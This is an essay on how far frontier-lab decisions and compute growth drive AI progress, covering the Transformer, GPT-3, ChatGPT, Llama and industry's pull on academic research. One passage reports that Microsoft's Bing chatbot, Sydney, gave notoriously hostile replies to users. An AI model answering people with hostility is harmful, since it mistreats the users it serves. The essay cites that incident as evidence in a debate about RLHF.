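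Broader measures don't show the same jump either. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested on 5 December that this is because models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers. A lab can have a much better base model but, for a while, see little improvement in its results.

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a good research tool but leaves out reinforcement learning, where Anthropic's recent history differs most from OpenAI's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the blogger began in 2024, compares the two labs on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's also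 doubled, but not until late 2025, so for about a year the speed-up at the frontier came from OpenAI.

Anthropic's experience with reasoning models is some of the best evidence that a lab's own methods matter, although the data are sparse. Anthropic was selling a reasoning model within six months of o1-preview's release. If nostalgebraist is right, it took more than twice as long to get the same acceleration from the idea, so learning that the method worked took much less time than learning to use it at full scale.

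### Who decides how much compute there is

If compute drives a large part of progress, it matters who controls its growth, and labs are limited by how many chips are made. Three firms supply essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Akimitsu gives that market a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,174, equivalent to about 2.4 equal-sized firms. A higher price for one component would do little harm, because each is a small part of the cost of the finished product, but if a component is unavailable, every lab has to wait.

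Investors and cloud companies also limit what the labs can do. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. This spending already takes up most of the operating profits of the big cloud companies that OpenAI and Anthropic rent from. If those companies' shareholders turned against this spending, both labs would have to slow down, whatever their own plans were.

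These common limits can make the labs' decisions look more alike than they are. When a new generation of chips arrives, the labs can all train larger models at about the same time. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled, so its share grew by a third. On a log scale, about 79% of OpenAI's growth kept pace with the world's and 21% came from gaining share.

A lab can't keep gaining share for ever. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two labs together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share after *t* years is

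20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

At this rate, one lab's share of chips doubles to about 40% in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. It would reach 100% in less than six years, which is impossible because other companies need chips too. If four or five labs grow this fast, they reach the limit sooner.

From then on, the labs' compute can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. For it to keep quadrupling, spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, even after allowing for cheaper computing. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that would mean over $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise frontier compute will grow more slowly, but progress could continue because chips will still improve and labs can find better methods.

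Better methods would then account for more of the remaining progress. A lab's private discoveries would therefore matter more than they did in the years Mertens and colleagues studied, when everyone could buy much more compute each year.

### Spending is also a decision

Labs' decisions can matter even if compute has a large effect, because labs decide how much compute to buy. The regression estimates how a model's score changes when compute rises, but not why one company trained a model with a hundred times as much compute as another. OpenAI's early bet on scale, for example, would appear in such data as an effect of compute, not as anything specific to OpenAI.

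The share of variation that compute explains can also be misleading. If every lab had spent the same amount on compute, compute would explain none of the differences between their models. But each lab would still have chosen to spend that much, and all the models would have been worse if the labs had spent less.

If a lab gives up some of its chips, other customers will probably take most of them while chips are scarce, and the more they take, the less the world's total compute use falls. Suppose a lab with 12% of the world's compute gives up half of it, and other customers take 80% of that half. The world then uses only about 1% less compute, although some of those chips may be used to recommend videos instead of training frontier models.

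Over several years the effect could be larger, because suppliers build factories and data centres when they expect orders. Epoch AI credits OpenAI with setting off the boom in AI computing when it launched ChatGPT, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled the following year. So some of the worldwide growth that seems independent of OpenAI was a response to it.

Spending less on compute quickly and visibly sets a lab back. If frontier training runs grow fourfold a year, a lab that trains with half as much compute as planned is six months behind schedule, assuming that its methods stay the same. The average lead among the top labs is only seven weeks, which is equivalent to about 20% more compute at that growth rate. A modest cut in one lab's budget can therefore move it from first place to third while delaying the best available model by only a few weeks.

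A lab also chooses how to use its compute, and this choice may matter more than the total amount. During the long plateau in its pre-training, OpenAI had more chips than almost any other lab and made its largest gains by using them for reinforcement learning. It could have put a similar number of chips into a bigger GPT-4 instead.

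## Four lab decisions said to have changed the field

OpenAI's choice between a bigger GPT-4 and more reinforcement learning concerned its own chips, but four other decisions are said to have changed how everyone used theirs. These were Google's publication of the Transformer in 2017, OpenAI's bet on scale with GPT-3 in 2020, its release of ChatGPT in 2022, and Meta's release of the Llama weights starting in 2023. Large changes followed each decision, but a rival might soon have done the same thing.

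### Google publishes the Transformer

In 2017 most leading translation programs used recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, so each step has to wait for the one before. The best ones also had attention, a mechanism that lets the network draw on whichever words are relevant. Google's *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) kept the attention and dropped the recurrence. Its network, the Transformer, compares all the words in a passage with each other at once, which lets many processors share the work. During training, a mask hides the later words of the output so the network can't copy the word it has to predict.

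On a standard English-to-German test, the Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), more than 2 points better than any earlier system. The English-to-French version trained in three and a half days on eight chips, a small fraction of the computing used to train the best competing systems. Google published the design, even though the company ran the world's best-known translation service and could have kept it as a trade secret.

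A month earlier, Facebook researchers had released a translation network that also replaced recurrence, but with convolutions, a technique from image recognition. So a second company had already seen that recurrence was the bottleneck.

OpenAI was one of the rivals that benefited from Google's paper. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, describes a prototype that he and his colleague Alec Radford built in mid-2017, just before the Transformer came out. It used LSTMs, the usual kind of recurrent network, and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Radford then trained a Transformer to predict text, and OpenAI released the result, the first GPT, in June 2018, one year after Google's paper.

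If Google had not published the transformer, the field would have been at most roughly four years behind. Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM at 352-fold in 2023, and frontier training compute usually grows by that much in about four years. This is a ceiling because it assumes that no one else would have found a replacement for the LSTM.

The real delay would almost certainly have been shorter, because people would have kept looking and Google's staff would have taken the idea with them when they changed jobs. One or two years seems a reasonable guess, but it is only a guess, since no rival's release indicates when someone else would have invented the Transformer.

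The effect on the direction of research is also hard to determine. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that even recurrent networks "probably would've worked" for large language models, and that the Transformer's advantage is mostly efficiency. But a 352-fold difference in cost determines whether anyone can afford to try. Branwen's follow-up essay, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022, with notes added up to 2025), points out that some much simpler networks without attention come surprisingly close in research but are still distinctly worse, and labs don't use them in practice. If several designs can come close to the Transformer's performance, the field would probably have developed large language models without it, but later and at greater expense.

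### OpenAI bets on scale

After 2017, any lab could train a Transformer, but OpenAI decided to train one far larger than most researchers thought worthwhile. GPT-3, which it announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as the largest version of GPT-2. Although GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word of internet text, it could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

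The bet was expensive for its time but small by the standards of a big technology company. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, estimates that the final training run cost $12 million and that all the computing, including experiments, cost $49 million. The 90% interval for the second figure is $15 million to $130 million.

Branwen argues that OpenAI's rivals had the means to build GPT-3 but not the conviction. Training it took only about twice as much compute as OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. Google Brain, Google's other AI lab, was too focused on work it could soon put into products. DeepMind expected general intelligence to need the right algorithms, which it would have to invent and fit together piece by piece over another decade or two, and it had enough money to wait.

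OpenAI had far fewer staff than DeepMind and no parent company with Google's income, so it could not have beaten DeepMind by copying its approach. In Branwen's view, OpenAI had little to lose by betting that simple networks would keep improving as they grew. This is a good reason to expect small labs to try things that large ones won't, even when the large ones could try them more easily.

As evidence, Branwen noted on 26 October 2020 that nobody had come near GPT-3 in the five months since its announcement. No other comparable model had even passed Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and came out before GPT-3. (The comparison leaves out mixture-of-experts models.)

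But outsiders couldn't see what DeepMind was doing. Rethink Priorities dates DeepMind's Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, to December 2020, less than ten weeks after Branwen's check. DeepMind didn't publish it until a year later, so what looked like a lack of conviction was partly a delay in publishing.

Cottier's study nevertheless supports the main point. It finds that Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data they needed, but were held back because they did not realise how useful such a model would be or how predictably bigger ones would improve. For other organisations, the main obstacle was compute, followed by expertise. Meta did not publish OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to copy GPT-3, until May 2022, and Cottier later wrote that he probably shouldn't have counted it as a success.

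Scaling was arguably coming anyway. In 2017, Baidu researchers published an early paper on how performance improves with scale. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were all training increasingly large language models before GPT-3. The largest models grew about elevenfold in a year, from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019 to Turing-NLG's 17 billion in February 2020. At that rate, a model slightly larger than GPT-3 would have appeared in early 2021, about nine months after GPT-3 did. Costs were also falling. Meta's final training run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's.

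Two data points are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI made the first of these models. But Cottier's estimates, which rest on his case studies, are similar. He thinks that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers, another group would have needed about six months to discover either a model as capable as GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. He also guesses that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's own scaling work by six months. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, so by his guess it would have taken about 13 months without that knowledge.

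These methods give delays of six, nine and 13 months. All three are much longer than the seven weeks by which one leading lab typically beats the next today, and Google and DeepMind would have led in the meantime. But even 13 months is short enough to rule out the strongest version of Branwen's claim, that rivals were too "deeply philosophically wrong" to catch up until it was too late.

Cottier's study estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months, partly to limit access to a powerful model, and that this probably slowed the spread of similar models. Cottier considers it plausible that OpenAI still published earlier than it needed to, if its aim was to be first. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do encouraged others to build similar models more than any other single factor.

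GPT-3 also changed the direction of research. Many researchers dismissed it at first, and one widely shared post called it a disappointing paper. By May 2022, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, DeepMind and Google Brain were both giving priority to scaling, and some specialities had more or less died out. One was the automated search for better network designs, which had helped less than making a standard network bigger. Gopher or a successor would probably have persuaded people that scaling worked a year later. Because the effect depended on somebody demonstrating a large model, and not on OpenAI in particular, GPT-3 mostly made the change in direction happen sooner.

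### OpenAI releases ChatGPT

OpenAI made ChatGPT by training a model from the GPT-3.5 series to hold a conversation, which didn't require a new scientific result. It released ChatGPT on a free website on 30 November 2022. A few days earlier, it had started selling developers access to a similar model, text-davinci-003, which didn't attract much attention.

UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, Reuters reported. The bank's analysts couldn't recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

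Other companies had comparable systems. Google had a conversational model called LaMDA, and Anthropic had an unreleased chatbot. Character.AI, a start-up founded by former Google researchers, had opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. In May of that year, Branwen had predicted that the tech giants would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to such models. This fairly described Google until OpenAI made it riskier for Google to do nothing.

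Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT came out. Bard initially ran on a version of LaMDA, and Google could hardly have moved so fast without a model that already worked. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged Google Brain with DeepMind and had the combined lab concentrate on Gemini, a language model to compete with OpenAI's.

Of the four cases, the merger is the clearest evidence that one lab redirected another's research. DeepMind had been developing Gato, a single model that played games, chatted and controlled a robot arm. In later notes, Branwen blames the merger and the new priority for ending that work, and says that similar but larger models have only recently started to appear. If that is right, ChatGPT delayed one line of research by a couple of years at a rival with plenty of chips. This is one observer's account, though,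 and DeepMind might have lost interest in Gato for other reasons.

ChatGPT's release was quite replaceable. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when it released ChatGPT, and it released GPT-4 15 weeks later, on 14 March 2023. Christiano thinks that people were badly underestimating language models and would probably have corrected this when GPT-4 came out, if not before. Branwen agrees that GPT-4, or perhaps a later version of Anthropic's Claude, might have had the same effect.

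The decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022 may have brought the boom forward by no more than about four months, since GPT-4, released the following March, might have started it anyway. OpenAI as a company mattered more than that one decision, because it made both models. Without them, the public would have had to wait for Google or Anthropic to risk a release, and both had been holding back.

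Much of the investment boom that followed ChatGPT's release, including the jump in Nvidia's sales, would have come somewhat later anyway, so attributing all of it to the release overstates its effect. A better measure, as Christiano suggests, is how many dollars the release moved forward and by how long.

### Christiano's few days

Christiano tried to estimate his own share of the acceleration. Between 2017 and 2020 he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second rates highly. His purpose was safety, since he saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising more capable systems. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT.

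His "wild guess" is that this work, together with early language model training, put him among the 100 people who did most to speed AI up, but not the top ten. He puts the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent over the period and thinks it may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed strongly in the comments, arguing that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI. If other labs had been about to develop RLHF themselves, they had had plenty of time to do it. Habryka put the interval between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was two and a half years, which makes the point stronger. The only other lab with an RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone to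 work.

Christiano replied that RLHF hadn't mattered that much. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 mostly by having it imitate highly rated answers, and had trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. He had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better. GPT-3.5 was also much stronger than the original GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was on a free chat website and the public hadn't noticed two years of progress.

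One commenter found the older model unimpressive in several small Turing tests, but ChatGPT seemed better at conversation on the first day. This is weak evidence that the training method made the difference, because OpenAI also changed other things between the two models.

A few weeks later, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became notorious for hostile replies. Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took this as a sign that the next best method couldn't produce a product that a company could sell. But Sydney also repeated itself far more than text-davinci-002 or Google's LaMDA, neither of which had RLHF, so Microsoft may have just trained it badly. Another comment suggested that RLHF makes good answers only slightly better but does much more to prevent bad ones, which would fit both sets of observations. Preventing bad answers could determine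 whether a large company worried about its reputation releases the product.

Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who would have replaced Christiano. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, as someone who would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka answered that Schulman worked at the same company and shared Christiano's concern for safety, so he wasn't an independent substitute. This objection seems right, because Schulman's example can show that Christiano was replaceable within OpenAI but not that another lab could have taken OpenAI's place.

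Christiano's most general complaint was that people credit too many things with too much. If GPT-3, ChatGPT, better chips, Google's caution and a dozen start-ups each get credit for a large share of AI investment, the shares soon add up to far more than the total. He then partly corrected himself. When influences are independent, their variances add up, rather than their sizes, so a hundred influences of $10 billion each would typically move investment by

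√100 × $10 billion = $100 billion

and not by $1 trillion. A hundred different decisions can therefore each have mattered by $10 billion without any contradiction.

By the end they disagreed less. Habryka had been counting all AI spending, including the internal budgets of companies such as Google, and put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion. On that basis $10 billion was only 2% to 5%, and Christiano was happy to accept it. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed human-level general AI by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated eight to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go disproportionately to the labs trying to build such AI and because a race between Google and Microsoft could have large effects that were hard to predict.

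Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least four to eight weeks. That is around ten times Christiano's estimate of his own effect, though other people also contributed to RLHF. Both estimates rest mostly on judgement and were made too early to account for the spending boom. Still, although the two men disagreed about almost every step of the reasoning, both put the effect of ChatGPT's launch at no more than four months.

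### Meta gives away Llama

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of Llama, its new family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had leaked the files to the public. In July Meta itself made Llama 2 widely available, on terms that allowed most companies to use it commercially.

Other large open-weight models came before Llama. OPT-175B, also from Meta, had been available to approved researchers since May 2022, and an international group called BigScience and Tsinghua University had both released models of similar size. But as of November 2022, Rethink Priorities was 90% confident that nobody could freely download a model clearly better than GPT-3. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter Llama beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters, which made it far cheaper to run.

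Researchers started using Llama immediately. In March 2023 a Stanford team turned the smallest Llama into a passable chatbot for under $600, using training examples written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Among competitors, the Chinese start-up 01.AI used Llama's design for its own models, and DeepSeek distilled R1 into Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The Next Web (2026) credits the Llama series with setting the template for open models and providing the basis for thousands of applications, research projects and rival products.

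Falcon-40B, the nearest substitute for Llama, came out only about three months after it. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi started training Falcon-40B in December 2022, before Llama came out, and released its weights in May 2023. Its scores were close to those of the largest Llama. Meta's example may have influenced the institute's decision to release the model, but not its decision to train it. Mistral and Alibaba released their own open-weight models later that year. Mistral is a less independent substitute than it seems, because its founders included researchers who had worked on Llama at Meta.

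Mark Zuckerberg, who made the decision for Meta, argued that opening any one model "isn't giving away a massive advantage over the next best models" (quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). This replaceability argument is more convincing for the leading labs, which already had better models, than for universities and small companies, which had nothing comparable.

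Llama differs from the other three cases because Meta changed its mind. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy and noted that Meta's shares rose 6%. Meta offered selected partners a private preview and said it hoped to open later versions (*Introducing Muse Spark*, 2026). Fortune (2026) observed that Muse Spark was then even less accessible than the models Meta's rivals sold.

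Meta's move left no gap in the supply of open models, so the supply had not depended on Meta alone. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot kept releasing strong open-weight models, and in the first half of 2026 the best of them were four to six months behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index. But a developer who wanted the best open model now mostly had to choose a Chinese one.

This test is better evidence about 2026 than about 2023. By the time Meta closed its flagship, its models had been falling behind for a while, and Chinese labs had built up their own research and users. Meta's withdrawal from a crowded field therefore had less effect than losing the best contributor to a small field would have had.

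The closed period was also short. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models distilled from Muse Spark. Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside the release, warning against letting a few companies control advanced AI. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he also defended distillation, which Anthropic had accused Chinese labs of using against it. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reports that Zuckerberg presented open American models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot, and suggests that Meta was also trying to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

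Meta released the weights of its larger model two months later (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion at a time, and can run on two high-end desktop computers. The licence restricts commercial use, and by then Meta had a newer version of Muse Spark. Meta, the largest open-weight developer in America, had closed its flagship in April but largely returned to its old policy by October, at least partly because of competition from labs that had learned from its earlier releases.

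### Which case is strongest

The cases below run from the strongest evidence of an effect to the weakest. The size of the effect would give a different order.

| Decision | Closest substitute | Likely delay without it | Change in direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | DeepMind's Gopher | 6 to 13 months | Large, but mostly a matter of timing |
| Releasing ChatGPT | OpenAI's own GPT-4 | Up to 4 months | Google merged its labs and reportedly dropped Gato |
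| Releasing Llama | Falcon-40B | About 3 months | Small by 2026, uncertain before then |
| Publishing the Transformer | Facebook's convolutional network | Perhaps 1 to 2 years, at most about 4 | Unknown |

GPT-3 comes first because a named rival had the chips and staff to build it, and three rough methods give similar estimates of the delay. Branwen also wrote down the argument about conviction in 2020, before anyone knew how well the bet would turn out. The evidence of a reaction is best for ChatGPT, but GPT-4 came out only 15 weeks later. An independent substitute for Llama and a later reversal both suggest that its effect was fairly modest. The Transformer may well have mattered most, but it comes last because no one can say much about when a similar design would have appeared without Google.

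People remember these four decisions because something big followed them, which creates a selection problem. Suppose the leading labs made a hundred comparable decisions over these years, and each had a 4% chance of coming just before a boom it did nothing to cause. About four would look historic by luck alone. A researcher who studies only the famous cases, however carefully, can't distinguish luck from influence.

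One partial remedy is to compare each famous decision with a similar one that most people have forgotten. Baidu published its scaling paper in 2017, and hardly anybody responded by building a giant model. Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public two months before ChatGPT. Meta offered researchers OPT-175B nine months before Llama. These earlier efforts make the famous decisions look less original, but they also show that doing roughly the same thing wasn't enough. OPT-175B was a worse model than Llama and much harder to run, and Baidu didn't follow up its paper with a GPT-3. In those two cases, the work itself seems to explain the different outcomes. Luck is harder to rule out with Character.AI, since by Branwen's account nobody inside or outside OpenAI expected ChatGPT to become so popular.

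Decisions not to do something are even easier to overlook. Christiano lists both GPT-3 and Google's early reluctance to scale up its language models among the influences on AI investment. Google had invented the Transformer and had more chips than OpenAI. If it had been less cautious in 2019, it might have built a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did.

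## How the labs shape research done outside them

Most AI researchers don't work for a frontier lab or any other company. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and industry 11%, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. But industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Epoch AI listed for 2025, and a university produced one. If the companies that make the models also influence what universities study, they affect the direction of AI far more than one would expect from their own staff and chips.

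### The compute divide

The term "compute divide" comes from *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020), an analysis of 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Large technology companies and the world's 50 top-ranked universities participated more in the main AI conferences after deep learning took off in 2012. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the gap between large firms and less prestigious universities to unequal access to computing power.

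*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examines who trained the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, out of a database of about 650 notable models. University labs made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams made about 81%.

The typical academic in a 2024 survey could use about four AI chips at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). OpenAI's research and training used the equivalent of about 870,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. America's shared national computing resources narrow the gap a little, but researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three quarters of the computing time on them from 2014 to 2023.

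Universities seem to move away from subfields that need more compute. Across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, Besiroglu and colleagues found that a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts went with a 1.7% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. In language modelling the fall was 2.8%. Companies may have moved into those subfields for commercial reasons and published more, so this doesn't prove that universities were priced out.

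A shortage of chips limits what academics can build more than it limits how much attention their papers get. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84% to 90% of the computing capability but only 27% to 32% of the citations. A paper with ten times as much capability ranked just 3.5 percentile points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year.

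Only 39% of the papers reported both the type and number of chips, though, and conference papers leave out most of what frontier labs do. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) studies a field where scale matters more and finds that institutions with more computing power do tend to produce more cited work.

### Hiring and funding

In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured industry's growing share of AI researchers, computing power and results. Industry hired 21% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and almost all of them by 2021.

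Industry's share of new PhDs has since fallen, from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 63% in 2024, according to Wally Boston's *AI in Academia*. The number of new PhDs going to industry seems to have been flat over those two years, though the education chapter of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) calls industry's share "flat". The total number of new PhDs rose by 22% and all of the growth went to academia, which would cut a 77% share to 77 ÷ 1.22 = 63%.

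Companies fund much less university AI research than governments and non-profits do. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) checked the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while governments and non-profits had funded 51%. Industry's share fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022. These figures are minimums because authors sometimes forget to thank a funder and may not mention free computing.

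Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers. They call company-funded research increasingly insular because it disproportionately cites other company-funded papers, though the other two groups in their data show the same tendency even more strongly.

Free computing could influence outside research more than grants do. Marciniak argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that universities that depend on a company's cloud credits may move towards topics that suit the company's platform. This is plausible, but Marciniak gives no measurements.

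### Whether AI research has narrowed

The most direct evidence about topics comes from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*. They searched for AI research among 1.84 million papers in an online archive, then used an algorithm to group words that tend to appear together, which produced 557 usable topics, such as recommendation systems and medical imaging.

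They measured diversity in three ways. One was to apply the Herfindahl-Hirschman index to topics instead of firms, so that a high value means a few topics take up most of the research. Another, the Rao-Stirling index, also allows for how different the topics are. For every pair of topics, it multiplies

share of topic A × share of topic B × distance between A and B

and adds up the results. A field split equally between image recognition and medical ethics therefore scores higher than one split between two kinds of image recognition. The last measure, Weitzman's, counts only how different the topics are and ignores how much work each one gets.

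On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. On Weitzman's measure, it mostly levelled off earlier. Some versions show a slight decline at the end, but "narrowing" is a strong word for what is mainly an end to the growth in diversity.

Papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure, even in random samples of equal size. Companies concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning. They did relatively little work on health, ethics or methods other than deep learning.

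The contrast is weaker between individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for the year and how much each published. Companies' research was narrower in eight of the nine basic versions of the analysis, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. The organisations with the narrowest research included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. These universities work closely with companies and may have picked up their priorities, or they may just be good at spotting popular topics.

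Klinger and colleagues found that company papers were cited about twice as often as others, and the ratio was still about 2.1 after adjusting for topic, year and the number of institutions involved. They call their study descriptive and don't claim that companies caused the narrowing of AI research. Their data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released.

More recently, however, industry's share of the most-cited AI papers has fallen, from 19 of the top 100 published in 2022 to six of those published in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. These figures overstate the decline because they exclude papers written jointly with universities. Counting joint papers, Google contributed to seven of the 2024 papers and Microsoft to five.

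Citations are also becoming a worse measure of companies' influence, because companies publish less of what they do. In 2025, developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models. Researchers can spend years studying a model without being able to cite the unpublished method that produced it. Stanford HAI counted about 34,000 publications on generative AI in 2024, out of 258,000 on AI. Much of the work on generative AI would hardly exist without the companies' models.

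### Models that outsiders study

Google's BERT shows how one company's release can create a research topic. BERT, a language model that came out in 2018, learns by filling in missing words. It was small enough for university researchers to run, and it became the standard model to compare new methods with. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of papers studying BERT and its close relatives at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, reaching 65, or about 3% of the conference's papers.

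This is the closest thing to a measurement of one lab's influence on outside research, but it's an upper limit. Without BERT, many of the same researchers would have asked the same questions about another model, such as the first GPT, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier.

A company can also release a model so that outsiders will work on its problems. When Meta released OPT-175B, it hoped outside researchers would help make such models more robust and less biased or toxic.

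Companies can decide what counts as a good result on a benchmark even if they didn't write it. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson tracked 20 benchmarks and found that companies, alone or with universities, had the leading model 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% from 2020. Academics with a new method therefore usually have to compare it with a company's model, which favours methods that resemble what the companies already do.

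Outside research also depends on what companies disclose. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models and estimated that purely academic teams released their code 81% of the time, compared with about 49% for purely industrial teams. The sample is small, so the true gap could be much narrower or wider.

When a lab offers only paid access to a model, its terms of service can restrict how researchers use the model, and the lab can suspend their accounts. Marciniak calls this "private governance", because the rules are private but affect work of public importance. An academic who wants to test a lab's safety claims may need that lab's permission.

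Companies have more direct control over their own staff. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two leaders of Google's ethics research, wrote a 2021 paper with outside academics on the risks of large language models. Google opposed its publication, and both left the company in the dispute that followed. The paper was still published and became well known, so Google affected who did this kind of research there much more than whether people could read it.

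### Ideas that the labs took from outside

Universities also influence the labs. The attention mechanism central to Google's Transformer came from a 2014 machine translation paper by academics, mostly at the University of Montreal. Two later examples came mainly from Stanford.

FlashAttention (2022) makes Transformers faster without changing their results. To compare all the tokens in a 10,000-token passage with each other, attention needs a table of 100 million entries. Chips used to spend much of their time moving this table in and out of their main memory. FlashAttention works through it in blocks small enough for the chip's fast local memory and never stores the full table. In the paper's tests, this made GPT-2 training up to three times as fast. PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use, has included FlashAttention since 2023.

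Direct preference optimisation, or DPO (2023), simplifies reinforcement learning from human feedback. It needs neither the second model that predicts people's preferences nor the reinforcement learning. Instead, it takes pairs of answers that people have already compared and adjusts the main model to reduce

−log σ(*β* × [log(*p*(better) ÷ *p*₀(better)) − log(*p*(worse) ÷ *p*₀(worse))])

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives an answer, *p*₀ is that probability before this training began, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result falls as the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to where they started. The constant *β* controls how far the model can move from its starting point. Meta used DPO to train Llama 3 in 2024.

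Both methods needed good ideas more than chips, but they improved techniques the labs had already chosen, the Transformer and training on human preferences. They show that a small group can speed up the labs' programme, not that it can change the programme's direction. An academic with a rival to the Transformer would have a harder time, since some methods show their full advantage only at a scale that universities can't afford.

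Groups outside the big labs can sometimes make up for having smaller models by using better data. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has almost 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but gets comparable results on several benchmarks. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the training data.

Neglected ideas can also survive in start-ups. Yann LeCun left Meta after clashing with its leadership over research direction and took his research on physical-world reasoning to a new company, which Meta then said it planned to work with. According to Axios, the big labs could eventually buy promising start-ups that run short of money. If they do, they will still choose which of the neglected ideas to pursue.

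### One lab or the whole industry

Nearly all of this evidence is about companies in general. It could all be true even if no single lab had much influence.

Suppose that universities devote 40% of their AI papers to language models, and that the figure would be 10% if no company had ever made one available. The industry's influence is then 30 percentage points. If just one lab had withheld its models, most researchers would have used a competitor's and the figure might have been 38%, so that lab's influence is only two points.

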